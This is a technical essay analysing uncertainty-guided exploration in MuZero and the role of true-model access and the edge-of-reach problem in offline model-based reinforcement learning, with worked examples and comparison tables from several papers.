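where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.5, a state has uncertainty 2 before the first visit, 0.67 after one visit, 0.22 after four and about 0.01 after a hundred. This is the paper's formula. Oren's thesis prints a minus sign before ε, which would make the uncertainty of an unvisited state negative. The thesis also counts visits to states only, while the paper counts each action in each state separately.

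The agent uses the true model during planning only for visit counts. The model doesn't correct the predicted rewards or hidden states, though the counts do give some information about where untried moves lead. Oren concedes that this access "violates the assumption that MuZero is able to learn entirely from interactions" and explains that it is "only introduced in order to evaluate the soundness of our method". The ensemble agent doesn't have this access.

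The counts are exact, but the uncertainty computed from them rests on an assumption. Oren makes the uncertainty proportional to 1/n because the variance of an average of n independent rewards shrinks at that rate. Rewards in the test environments aren't random, so one visit is enough to learn the result of a move, yet the formula still assigns an uncertainty of 0.67 after that visit. The counter therefore identifies exactly which states are new to the agent, but only roughly measures how uncertain the agent should be.

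An exact counter is also a poor guide in larger worlds, where states rarely repeat. Oren and colleagues tried one on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with an AlphaZero agent that already had the rules. They considered the counter unsuited to these games because it treats any two different states as unrelated, but the agent still compared well with ordinary AlphaZero.

### How the search uses the counts

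When a simulated path ends, the search passes its uncertainty back toward the current state, discounting it by γ² per step as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. Suppose a path makes two familiar moves with local uncertainty 0.01 each, then a move the agent has never made, with uncertainty 2. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out everything after the third move, the total is

0.01 + 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.81² × 2 = 1.33

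which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.15. If all three moves were familiar, the total would be 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.16.

Many simulated paths begin with the same action, so the search has to combine their uncertainties. The same networks evaluate all the paths, so the errors may be correlated. The revised paper therefore uses an upper bound, the average of the paths' standard deviations. For four paths that each have a standard deviation of 1, this bound is 1, whereas independent errors would give 0.5.

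The search then adds the weighted standard deviation to its usual score for each action, which already includes a bonus for rarely simulated branches:

estimated value + β × standard deviation + search bonus

With β = 1, an action with estimated value 0 that leads to the unvisited state scores 1.15 before the search bonus, while a familiar action with value 0.5 and standard deviation 0.16 scores 0.66. The search therefore simulates the first action more often. MuZero chooses its real moves according to how often it has simulated them, so the agent tends to move toward the unvisited state.

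In the paper's experiments, the agent did this only in exploratory episodes. It ran an equal number of ordinary episodes, in which it tried to maximize reward. During exploration, Oren and colleagues also stopped using the learned policy to guide the search, since it would have steered the search back toward actions that had worked before.

### Uncertainty beyond the end of the tree

A search tree is often too shallow to reach places the agent hasn't explored. In the paper's main experiment, the agent simulated 50 moves before each real one. With two actions available, spreading these simulations evenly would reach only about five moves ahead, while the goal was 40 moves away. The agent therefore also needs an estimate of the uncertainty beyond the last state of each path, which the thesis and the paper obtain differently.

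In the thesis, the true model looks further ahead. From the last state on a path, it repeats the last action h more times and records the local uncertainties u₀, u₁ and so on up to uₕ. Oren then assumes that every later step is as uncertain as the last one examined. The value uncertainty is

U = Σ γ²ⁱ uᵢ + γ²ʰ/(1 − γ²) · uₕ

where the sum runs over i from 0 to h − 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ²) comes from adding up an endless series of equal uncertainties, each discounted by a further γ².

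For example, let h = 2 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent has visited the first state four times, the second once and the third never. The local uncertainties below use the paper's count formula with ε = 0.5.

| State | Visits | Local uncertainty | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the path | 4 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| One step further | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Two steps further, and all later steps | 0 | 2 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
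| Total | | | | 7.67 |

The unvisited state contributes 90% of the total. If the agent had visited it four times, the total would be only 1.53. The total would also be 1.53 if the first unvisited state were one step further away, because the look-ahead would stop before reaching it.

Repeating the last action suits Slide, one of Oren's test environments, because the agent reaches the goal there by climbing at every step. A look-ahead that repeats "up" therefore follows the best possible route toward the unexplored top. Repeating the last action would be much less useful in a maze with many turns.

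Oren and colleagues drop the look-ahead and train a network to predict value uncertainty from MuZero's hidden states, using the uncertainty Bellman equation. The network must therefore generalize to places the agent hasn't seen. They build its training targets from the true counts, and the training signal also updates the networks that compute the hidden states. They expect this to help keep the hidden states distinct, because a state that leads to unexplored areas now needs a different prediction from one that doesn't.

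One passage in the paper describes the uncertainty at the end of a path as relying entirely on this network, but another sets a minimum. The agent uses the network's prediction or the local uncertainty divided by 1 − γ², whichever is larger. This minimum is the thesis's formula with h = 0. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, a local uncertainty of 2 gives a minimum of about 200, so an unvisited state would count as highly uncertain even if the network's prediction for it were too low.

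### The count agent and the ensemble agent

Oren tested both agents on two tasks that random exploration almost never solves. In Slide, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide and needs 60 upward moves to reach the top. It slips back one position when it tries to stay put and ten when it climbs down. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth to gain momentum. The fastest solution takes about 90 of the 200 steps allowed. The car's position and speed are continuous, so Oren divided them into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and counted visits to each cell.

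The ensemble had five members, each with its own fixed random function to keep them diverse. The usual variance across their predictions still failed because of how MuZero represents numbers. The network assigns a probability to each whole number in a range, and its prediction is the average. Oren found that these averages tended to be close to zero on unfamiliar inputs, so the variance there was too low.

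Suppose one network divides its probability equally between −10 and 10, and another puts all of it on 0. Both distributions average 0, so the variance of the networks' predictions is zero. Oren instead calculated the variance between networks in the probability of each number, then added up these variances, which gives 0.375 here. This measure detects the disagreement, but it is no longer on the scale of rewards. Oren searched for the weight β between 10 and 10⁸ for the ensemble and between 0.1 and 100 for the counts.

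Each agent had ten training runs per task under two reward schemes. In the main scheme, the only reward came at the goal and was larger the sooner the agent reached it. In the other, the agent lost one point per step until it reached the goal.

| Task and rewards | Count agent | Ensemble agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slide, reward only at the goal | Learned reliably | Learned reliably |
| Mountain Car, reward only at the goal | Learned reliably | Learned reliably |
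| Slide, −1 per step | Learned reliably, with difficulty | Did not learn reliably |
| Mountain Car, −1 per step | Learned reliably | Learned reliably |

Under the main scheme, ordinary MuZero failed to learn either task. The count agent's success is good evidence that the search and the training changes can work together. The ensemble agent's success matters more for practical use because that agent had no access to the true model. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, since Oren tuned β for each estimator and task until most runs explored successfully.

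On Slide with a penalty per step, the method could handle the task with counts but not reliably with the ensemble, which suggests that the estimator was at fault. But the count agent also had the look-ahead, which examined real states beyond the end of the tree, while the ensemble agent relied on disagreement about the value of the last state. The ensemble agent may have failed because it didn't account for states far enough ahead, even if its local estimates were adequate. The chosen β may also have suited one reward scheme better than the other. Running the count agent without the look-ahead would distinguish the effect of the look-ahead from a fault in the local estimates.

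### Using the count agent to test the training

With the estimator replaced, Oren could also test the changes to training. MuZero learns the value of a state partly from the rewards that followed it, so exploration can distort that value. Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The right door gives a reward of 1 and the left door gives −1. If the agent tries both equally often while exploring, it learns that standing between them is worth 0, although it could always take the right door and earn 1.

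In Oren's remedy, the agent runs two searches at every exploratory step, one to choose the move and one to estimate the return it could get by maximizing reward. It trains on the larger of that estimate and the return it actually obtained. The value therefore rises when exploration yields a higher return than the estimate, and otherwise stays unchanged.

In Mountain Car, training only on the search's estimates during exploratory episodes prevented the agent from learning to reach the goal. Training on the larger of the search's estimate and the actual return solved this, and also did substantially better than training only on actual returns. In Slide, it was only slightly better than training on actual returns, mostly in stability. Each variant had five runs. All of them used the count agent because counting took less computation than an ensemble. Oren expects the findings to hold for any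 estimator that is reliable enough for effective exploration, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Deep Sea with three transition models

Oren and colleagues moved the test to a 40-by-40 version of Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent reaches the goal only by moving right at every step. The agent can reach only 820 squares, but just one of about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences leads to the goal. The agent has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies from square to square, so it can't succeed by learning to repeat one action.

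They compared three transition models. The first was the true model, as in AlphaZero, with RND as the uncertainty estimator. The second was MuZero's learned model with true visit counts. The third was a learned model trained to predict the actual next state, also with RND. The third model's predictions resemble real states, so RND can detect whether they are familiar, and the agent needs no oracle while it plans.

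For each model, they tested three ways to explore. One agent used uncertainty throughout its search. Another searched only for reward, then added an uncertainty bonus when it chose its real move. This bonus combined the move's local uncertainty with the learned network's estimate of the uncertainty that followed. The third explored by random variation, like ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent first reached the goal, over successful runs only, with the standard deviation.

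| Transition model and estimator | Use of uncertainty | Steps to goal | Runs that found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model, RND | Throughout the search | 10,539 ± 9,006 | 94% of 35 |
| | Only when choosing the real move | 22,801 ± 7,514 | 91% of 35 |
| | None | – | 0% of 20 |
| MuZero's model, true counts | Throughout the search | 14,339 ± 6,845 | 100% of 23 |
| | Only when choosing the real move | 29,945 ± 8,113 | 57% of 21 |
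| | None | – | 0% of 20 |
| Model trained on real states, RND | Throughout the search | 15,241 ± 3,236 | 95% of 20 |
| | Only when choosing the real move | 22,497 ± 6,645 | 85% of 20 |
| | None | – | 0% of 20 |

Using uncertainty throughout the search roughly halved the number of steps with the true model and with MuZero's model, and reduced it by a third with the model trained on real states. The averages understate the advantage with true counts because they leave out the nine runs in which the simpler agent never found the goal.

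With the model trained on real states, both agents that used uncertainty discovered new squares at a similar pace for most of training. Their paces diverged near the end, when few unvisited squares remained and the agent had to make a long series of correct moves to reach them. Oren and colleagues suggest that the search identified the right direction more reliably, and so more times in a row.

They also used visit counts in an example run with the true transition model and RND. The agent's uncertainty came from RND and the uncertainty network, and the counts were only a reference for the researchers. At several points in training, they mapped the uncertainty from the search, the network's own prediction, and the true counts for each square of the grid. In this visual comparison from one run, the search assigned high uncertainty to squares that led toward unvisited ones more consistently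 than the network alone did.

### What changed along with the estimator

The clearest comparisons are between agents with the same transition model, because they share an estimator and β. The count experiments show that with reliable local uncertainty, MuZero can explore effectively even though its hidden states don't correspond to real ones. They show less clearly how much the uncertainty-aware search contributes. The simpler agent's formula needs counts only for the actions available in its current state, which an ordinary counter can supply. The agent with uncertainty-aware search receives counts for states several moves ahead, which requires the true model. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this extra information. The agents whose model was trained on real states don't have this problem, and the search still helped them, though by less.

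Comparing estimators across the table is riskier. With uncertainty throughout the search, the agent with true counts needed 14,339 steps and the one with RND and a learned model needed 15,241. These results don't establish that RND is almost as good as exact counts, because the two agents also had different transition models, and a better model could have compensated for a worse estimator. The difference is also small compared with the variation between runs. In an earlier version of the paper, with fewer runs, the order was reversed, with the count agent needing 17,871 steps and the other 14,119.

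Oren and colleagues also gave the model trained on real states a simpler input. Deep Sea normally shows the agent its position as a single marked square on a 40-by-40 grid, which is 1,600 numbers. They converted this into 80 numbers, 40 for the row and 40 for the column, to make the model easier to learn. MuZero's model did not receive this encoding. The encoding may also have helped RND recognize unfamiliar squares, and an agent that had to find such a representation by itself might have done worse.

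Oren and colleagues also tuned β separately for each model, using 1 with the counts and 10 with RND. The uncertainty network had twice the weight in training MuZero's model, and in the count agent it learned from uncertainty totals computed by the search. The listed training budget was 35,000 steps for MuZero's model and 45,000 for the other two, which may have lowered the success rate of the slower count agent.

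No agent in the table combines the model trained on real states with true counts. Such an agent could keep the same encoding, training and budget as the one with RND, with only β adjusted to the new scale. Comparing the two would measure how much exploration the agent loses because RND is imperfect.

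## Replacing the learned model with the true one

In Oren's experiment, true visit counts replaced the uncertainty estimator while MuZero kept its learned model. A researcher can instead give the true model to an agent that normally relies on uncertainty estimates. If the agent needs those estimates only because its learned model makes mistakes, it should do at least as well without them once it has the true model.

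Offline reinforcement learning suits this test because many offline methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from the rewards their model predicts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave a theoretical justification for the penalty. Let η(π) be the real return of a policy π. Let u(s, a) be a number at least as large as the model's error for that state and action, and let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's path through the learned model. If the agent fully optimizes the penalized reward with a suitable weight λ, the policy π̂ that it finds satisfies

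η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ · ε(π)

for every policy π. With a perfect model, u and ε can be zero everywhere, so π̂ is the best policy. The theory therefore predicts that an agent with the true model needs no penalty.

### Nine datasets with the true dynamics

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each method they examined trains a model on the fixed dataset, uses it to generate rollouts from states in the dataset, and trains a policy and a value network on a mixture of recorded and generated steps. The rollouts are short, often one to five steps, to keep the model's errors from accumulating.

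The methods differ mainly in their penalties, which all become zero when the true model replaces the learned one. Without the penalties, the methods are the same algorithm, so one set of runs tests them all. The table compares these runs with MOBILE, one of the strongest penalty-based methods, on nine datasets from the D4RL benchmark. Walker2d is a two-legged walker. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from everything an agent experienced up to that level, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained policy and a fully trained one. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert's performance.

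| Task and data | Learned model with penalty | True model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

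With the true dynamics, the average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" in this setting, which is accurate for five of the nine datasets. On two of the HalfCheetah datasets, the scores barely changed.

They also tested intermediate models by blending the next states and rewards of the learned and true models in different proportions. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, MOPO failed as the blend approached the true model, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200. Blending shrinks every error by the same proportion, but a model that improved through training might keep larger errors far from its data, so its penalty might not fade in the same way.

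### Values that nothing corrects

Suppose an agent's dataset covers squares 1 to 3 of a corridor that continues to the right, and its rollouts last two steps. A rollout that starts on square 3 and moves right steps from 3 to 4, then from 4 to 5. No rollout reaches square 5 before its last step, so the agent can never generate a step that begins there. Sims and colleagues call square 5 an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. A rollout from square 1 can end on square 3, but square 3 is not an edge-of-reach state because other rollouts start there.

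When the agent updates the value of moving right from square 4, the target includes the estimated value of square 5. The agent never trains that estimate, even with a perfect model and unlimited rollouts. Suppose the corridor contains no rewards, but the network happens to give square 5 a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, square 4 then gets a value of 9 and square 3 a value of 8.1, and the policy learns to move toward square 5.

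The error can also grow, because one network estimates all the values, and raising the estimate for one square may also raise those of neighboring squares. If the estimate for square 5 stays 20% above the estimate for square 4, each update multiplies the estimate for square 4 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 300 updates, an estimate of 1 grows to about 10 billion without any reward. An agent learning online would walk to square 5, find nothing there and correct its estimate.

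### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

Value estimates also explode with a learned model if the agent has no penalty. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, Sims and colleagues found that they grew beyond 10 billion while performance stayed poor. The learned model's rewards were far too small to cause this. They averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, whereas value estimates that large would require rewards of around 100 million per step, because at γ = 0.99 a constant reward is worth 100 times its size. On two other datasets, the learned model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones, at 4.89 against 5.01 and 2.37 against 2.44.

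The agent without a penalty therefore failed on this dataset with either model, while the agent with a learned model and a penalty did well. This suggests that the scores in the table fell because the penalty disappeared, not because accurate predictions are harmful. Generating rollouts with the true model while keeping the learned ensemble's penalty would test this more directly.

Sims and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism in a small world where they could compute the correct values. An agent moved across a plane by adding its action to its position. Rollouts started inside a central square and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Even with the true dynamics, the agent improved only briefly, then learned to ignore the rewards and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states and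 changed nothing else, a correction to only 0.4% of the states that occurred during training.

This is the best evidence for the mechanism because the researchers changed only the values hypothesized to cause the problem. They had no correct values to insert for the simulated robots, so the evidence there is less direct.

### Pessimism about values

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), the remedy Sims and colleagues propose, does not penalize model uncertainty in these robot tasks. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate as the target. The networks' estimates differ most at states they have never trained on, so the lowest estimate tends to be conservative at the edge of reach. In the small world, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

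On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true one. Its lowest score with the true model was 76.4. For the true model, the researchers retuned one setting, which controls how much the value networks differ from each other. RAVL's success fits the edge-of-reach explanation but doesn't prove it, since taking the lowest of ten estimates counteracts overestimation from any cause.

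RAVL still depends on epistemic uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about values instead of dynamics. Model uncertainty also remains relevant, since Sims and colleagues combined RAVL with a penalty for it to improve results on tasks where the agent learned from images.

### What a high score says about the estimator

Penalties for model uncertainty may have worked because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain. A penalty there makes the overestimated states less attractive to the agent. As evidence, Sims and colleagues report correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. Even at the highest correlation, the two share only about a quarter of their variance, so it remains unclear how much of the penalty's benefit comes from this overlap.

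Still, the experiment shows why task performance is weak evidence of an uncertainty estimator's accuracy. When the agent plans with the true model, the correct model uncertainty is zero, so an estimator that outputs zero is perfect. Yet the agent scores about 8 on Walker2d. An agent with a crude penalty that grows with distance from the dataset, regardless of the model's accuracy there, might score much higher.

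The experiment doesn't show that the penalties were inaccurate, either. When Lu and colleagues checked similar penalties against the simulator, the best ones ranked the true errors fairly well. A penalty can be a reasonable estimate of model error and still improve the score mainly for another reason. Swapping in the true model can reveal a fault besides model error, but the estimator's accuracy has to be measured separately.

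### Longer rollouts as another remedy

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis of Sims and colleagues and removed the penalty. Its agent, NEUBAY, uses much longer rollouts. The value at the end of an H-step rollout enters the target for the first state with weight γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200, so an error in the final value affects the target much less in a long rollout.

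NEUBAY uses the disagreement among 100 networks only to decide when to stop. The researchers set the stopping threshold based on how high disagreement gets on the recorded data. The table gives the average score over 12 datasets for four thresholds.

| Share of recorded steps below the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 100% | 80.1 |

The strictest threshold gave the worst score, although it should exclude the most model error. This happened because it shortened the rollouts, and the values were again severely overestimated. All four rows use the same estimator, whose rank correlation with the true error was 0.80 on one HalfCheetah dataset. A researcher who judged the estimator only by task performance could have called it useless or excellent, depending on the threshold.

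Ni and colleagues then added a penalty to their agent. Small penalties left the average score almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. The effect differed greatly between tasks. A well-chosen penalty weight raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. On four maze tasks with a four-legged robot, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

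Long rollouts aren't a general solution, because they need a model whose errors stay small for hundreds of steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that short rollouts accumulate bias from value estimates, while long ones accumulate model error. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), offline methods often still resort to short rollouts or deliberately cautious value estimates.

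Model error may also matter more outside these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on the main offline tasks, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) studied MBPO, the online method MOPO is based on, with single-step rollouts. It worked well on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, but on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite it never improved on a random policy. In the Gym tasks, model error settled below 25% of the size of the correct output. In the failed hopper tasks it settled above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero. Other failed tasks had smaller errors, so the model was probably not the only problem.

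### Penalizing the true error

A researcher can also keep the learned model and replace only the penalty. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues penalized each step by the actual distance between the learned model's prediction and the simulator's next state. They tested this penalty on HalfCheetah's mixed data and on a harder task in which the agent had to use recordings of running to learn to jump. The table gives average returns over six runs, with standard deviations.

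| Penalty | Running, mixed data | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Largest deviation predicted by any network (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 |

Yu and colleagues present the true-error penalty as an upper bound and take the small gap between it and MOPO as a sign that their uncertainty estimates work. The running task doesn't support this reading, because the agent without a penalty had the same average as MOPO and therefore the same gap. On the jumping task a penalty clearly helped, but MOPO's estimate did better than the true error, so the true error can't be an upper bound.

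One possible reason is that the weight λ suited MOPO's penalty better, since the two penalties have different scales. Another is the edge-of-reach problem. The true error is small wherever the model is accurate, including at states whose value estimates are never corrected, while overestimating the error at those states gives some protection. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covers only two tasks, because on two others the researchers could not obtain the true error from the simulator for the recorded data.

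### The true model as a reference

Some comparisons include an agent with the true dynamics only to estimate how much model error lowers the score. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Wang, Bao and colleagues, includes reference results for planners that use the true dynamics. If the same planner scores 60 with a learned model and 90 with the true one, the model's mistakes lower that planner's score by an estimated 30 points. The 90 may not be the best possible score, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss a distant reward even with perfect predictions.

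*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned ensemble with the simulator itself in online agents that roll a model forward to improve their value targets or policy updates. The researchers ran each agent with both models on five control tasks, nine times each. The true model helped only slightly. The best improvement, about 20%, came from using it for the value targets, and in most cases rollouts longer than five steps added little. Long rollouts for policy updates could reduce performance even with the true dynamics. The researchers concluded that the main limitation lies outside the model.

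They left out methods that train on generated steps as if they were real, because they considered it obvious that a perfect model could improve those methods without limit. The offline methods that Sims and colleagues tested train this way, and with short rollouts from a fixed dataset, many of them did far worse with the true model than with a learned one. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, the score was 7.7 with the true dynamics and 115.2 with a learned model and a penalty, so a reference row with the true dynamics would not have shown the upper limit on performance.

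## How access to the true model breaks the claim of learning from scratch

An agent that plans with the simulator's own dynamics hasn't learned its model from experience. Oren's count agent is a harder case because it learned its transitions, rewards and values from experience, and used the true model only to look up how often it had visited the states in its plans. Oren defends this by saying that the true model is "only used to estimate the uncertainty with planned actions".

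Use of the true model is diagnostic if only the researcher sees the result and it changes nothing the agent does or learns, and operational if it affects the agent's actions, data, training or settings. The maps on which Oren and colleagues compared uncertainty with true counts were diagnostic, but the counts in the agent's search were operational because the agent used them to choose its moves.

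### From a count to everything the agent learns

During planning, the agent uses the true model to find the real state each planned action would lead to, and that state's visit count steers the search. The agent therefore tends to move toward states with low counts. It stores the rewards and next states it observes, trains its networks on them, and uses those networks in its next search. The counts come from the agent's own experience, but without the true model it could not have known which state's count to look up, because that depends on where an untried action leads.

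In the Deep Sea experiment, information from the true model could also reach the count agent's networks more directly, even when it didn't change the agent's next move. The agent's uncertainty network learned from totals that already included counts for states the agent had only planned to reach, and this training also changed the networks that compute hidden states.

### Two untried actions

Suppose the effect of each action varies from square to square on a small grid, as in Deep Sea, so trying an action on one square doesn't reveal what it does on another. The agent is on a square where it has never tried action A or action B. One of them leads to a square where it has tried every action four times, and the other leads to a square it has never visited. Given the agent's experience, each action is equally likely to be the one that leads to the unvisited square, so the agent has no reason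 to prefer either.

The search now uses true counts. I calculated the table assuming that A leads to the familiar square, using the paper's formula 1/(n + ε) with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the action itself | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty of the next action | 0.22 | 2 |
| Total over two moves | 2.18 | 3.62 |

The agent could compute the first row from its own experience, because it has tried neither action, but the second row requires the true model. If the two actions have the same estimated value, the search will now favor B. The agent has learned one bit of information about the dynamics (which of two equally likely arrangements is real) without trying either action. In Oren's thesis, the counter records visits to the state an action leads to, so A and B already differ at the first step.

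### When the leak matters

In a deterministic environment, the true model adds no information while a plan repeats moves the agent has already made, because the agent could follow its own records to the same states and find the same counts. The model starts to leak information at the first untried action in a plan, or just after it if the counter records actions as well as states. The leak has no effect if the extra counts don't change the search's choices or the training targets, for example when A and B both lead to new squares with no familiar ones nearby.

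This assumes that the agent can recognize a state it has visited before. If one place can produce different camera images, the counter also relies on the true model to identify which images show the same place. An agent that learns from scratch would have to learn this itself.

The value of each bit depends on how many steps the agent would need to learn it by trying. A wrong guess wastes about two moves on a grid where the agent can step back, but in Deep Sea it wastes the rest of the episode. An otherwise perfect explorer that had to guess at each of the 40 choices on the way to the goal would guess wrong 20 times on average. Each wrong guess would waste at most one 40-step episode, so the explorer would lose at most 800 steps on average. This is small compared with the 14,339 steps that the count agent needed, but the count agent was far from a perfect explorer, so the hints may have saved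 it much more.

The leak can also grow with the number of actions. If only one of 16 untried actions leads somewhere new, identifying it takes four bits. Frequent queries add to the leak too. With 50 simulated moves before each real one, an exploratory episode of 40 real moves could include 2,000 queries.

The leak could be most misleading in safety tests. Suppose 100 corridors each contain an untried action that drops the agent into the same pit. After one fall, a counter with the true model marks the pit as familiar from every corridor, so an agent that seeks new states will tend to avoid it. Without the true model, the agent might have to fall once in each corridor to learn where these actions lead.

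### Leaks through the researcher

Information from the true model can also reach an agent through the researcher's decisions, even if the agent's code never calls the simulator's rules. Suppose a researcher trains eight versions of an agent and keeps the one whose uncertainty best matches the true errors on unvisited squares. This choice provides at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but it may determine whether the agent explores successfully. Stopping training when the true error is lowest has a similar effect, because the agent can't measure its own error on squares it hasn't visited.

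Rescaling the agent's uncertainty using true errors can leak more information about the true model. A single scaling factor for the whole grid contains little information about any particular square, but a separate factor for each of the 64 combinations of square and action would show where the agent's model is wrong.

Oren tuned the exploration weight β separately for each estimator and task, which had a similar effect. The aim was for the search to rank unvisited states first, the goal's reward second, and everything else below them. Even the ensemble agent, which ran without the true model, used a weight that came from earlier trials in the same environment. An agent facing that environment for the first time would not have had those trials to draw on.

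The RND agents in Deep Sea also depended on such knowledge. Oren and colleagues designed the RND networks to give small errors for observed state-action pairs and large errors for unobserved ones. They also scaled the output so that the uncertainty of unobserved pairs was well above the game's minimum reward. Checking both properties requires knowledge of the environment that an agent doesn't have when it has just started exploring.

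Tuning on the test environment is common in reinforcement learning, and it helps an agent much less than having true counts during planning. It can also sometimes be avoided. In another experiment, an AlphaZero agent had to write short programs in SUBLEQ, a programming language with only one instruction. Oren and colleagues set β to 1 without trying other values, and ran parallel episodes with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1.

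Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to measure its effect, can leak in the same way if they use only the count agent, as Oren's did. One ablation varied which search the policy network learned to imitate from exploratory episodes. The options were the search that chose the exploratory moves, a second search that optimized only for reward, or the exploratory search when exploration had succeeded and the reward search when it had failed. Imitating only the reward search slowed learning in Slide and did more harm in Mountain Car. Imitating the exploratory search caused no significant harm, even in episodes where exploration had failed.

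Oren attributes this to β, which was set so that reward would outweigh uncertainty once the agent found the goal. This works with true counts because the bonus reliably shrinks as the agent revisits a state. An ensemble that stays uncertain about familiar states might keep exploring, and imitating its search could then do harm. A researcher who used these ablations to choose a training method for an ensemble agent would be relying on evidence that only the true model could provide.

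### Three kinds of access

Theorists have studied how much a simulator can help a learner. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What the learner can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | Begin at a starting state and live with the consequences of each action |
| Resets to visited states | Also return to any state it has already encountered and continue from there |
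| Queries at any state | Choose any state and action and observe a reward and a next state |

Querying arbitrary states is often impractical, because the learner may not know which robot positions or game screens are possible. Resets avoid this problem, and many simulators can save and restore a state.

Resets can make an intractable problem tractable. Suppose the correct value of every action under the best policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the best action in each state beats the others by a fixed margin. If the learner can query any state, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with d and the episode length H. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that if the learner can only run ordinary episodes, the number can grow exponentially with the smaller of d and H. Li,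 Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, then showed that a polynomial number is enough if the learner can also reset to states it has already visited, which they compare to using save files in a video game.

The proof by Wang and colleagues uses a world in which every move has at least a 50% chance of leading to a dead end. The learner can discover the best action only by guessing it from exponentially many actions or by surviving until the last step. With 40 steps, it must survive 39 moves, and its chance of doing so is at most 1 in 550 billion. With resets, the learner can return to the last state before the dead end and try again. Almost every action has at least a one-in-six chance of avoiding the dead end, so the learner would reach the last step after at most 234 tries on average.

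*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) extended the benefit of resets to more general value functions, including neural networks. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions that contains the correct one, and must eliminate the wrong ones. This is difficult when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a candidate predicts a value of 5 after some action, and the real outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The prediction is correct, but its squared error is 25 every time. If the outcome is always 0, the same prediction is wrong, and its squared error is also 25. The learner can't distinguish the two cases from one outcome, but if it repeatedly resets to the same state and takes the same action, the average outcome will approach 5 in the first case and stay at 0 in the second.

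Their theorem also requires the environment to have low coverability, a number C that is small if one distribution over states and actions can represent the behavior of all policies. No policy may visit any state and action more than C times as often as this distribution does. With N candidate functions, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples on the order of

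H⁵ · C² · log(N/δ) / ε⁴

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The result covers, for example, an agent whose images combine a few states it can control with a background that changes by itself. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the same assumptions are not enough in ordinary episodes, but they don't prove it.

More access to the environment doesn't help every learner. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied learners that start with a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. They proved that resets to visited states do not make efficient learning possible in general, even if the set contains the best policy. Wang and colleagues note that in environments small enough to represent in a table, the known bounds on the number of samples needed are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

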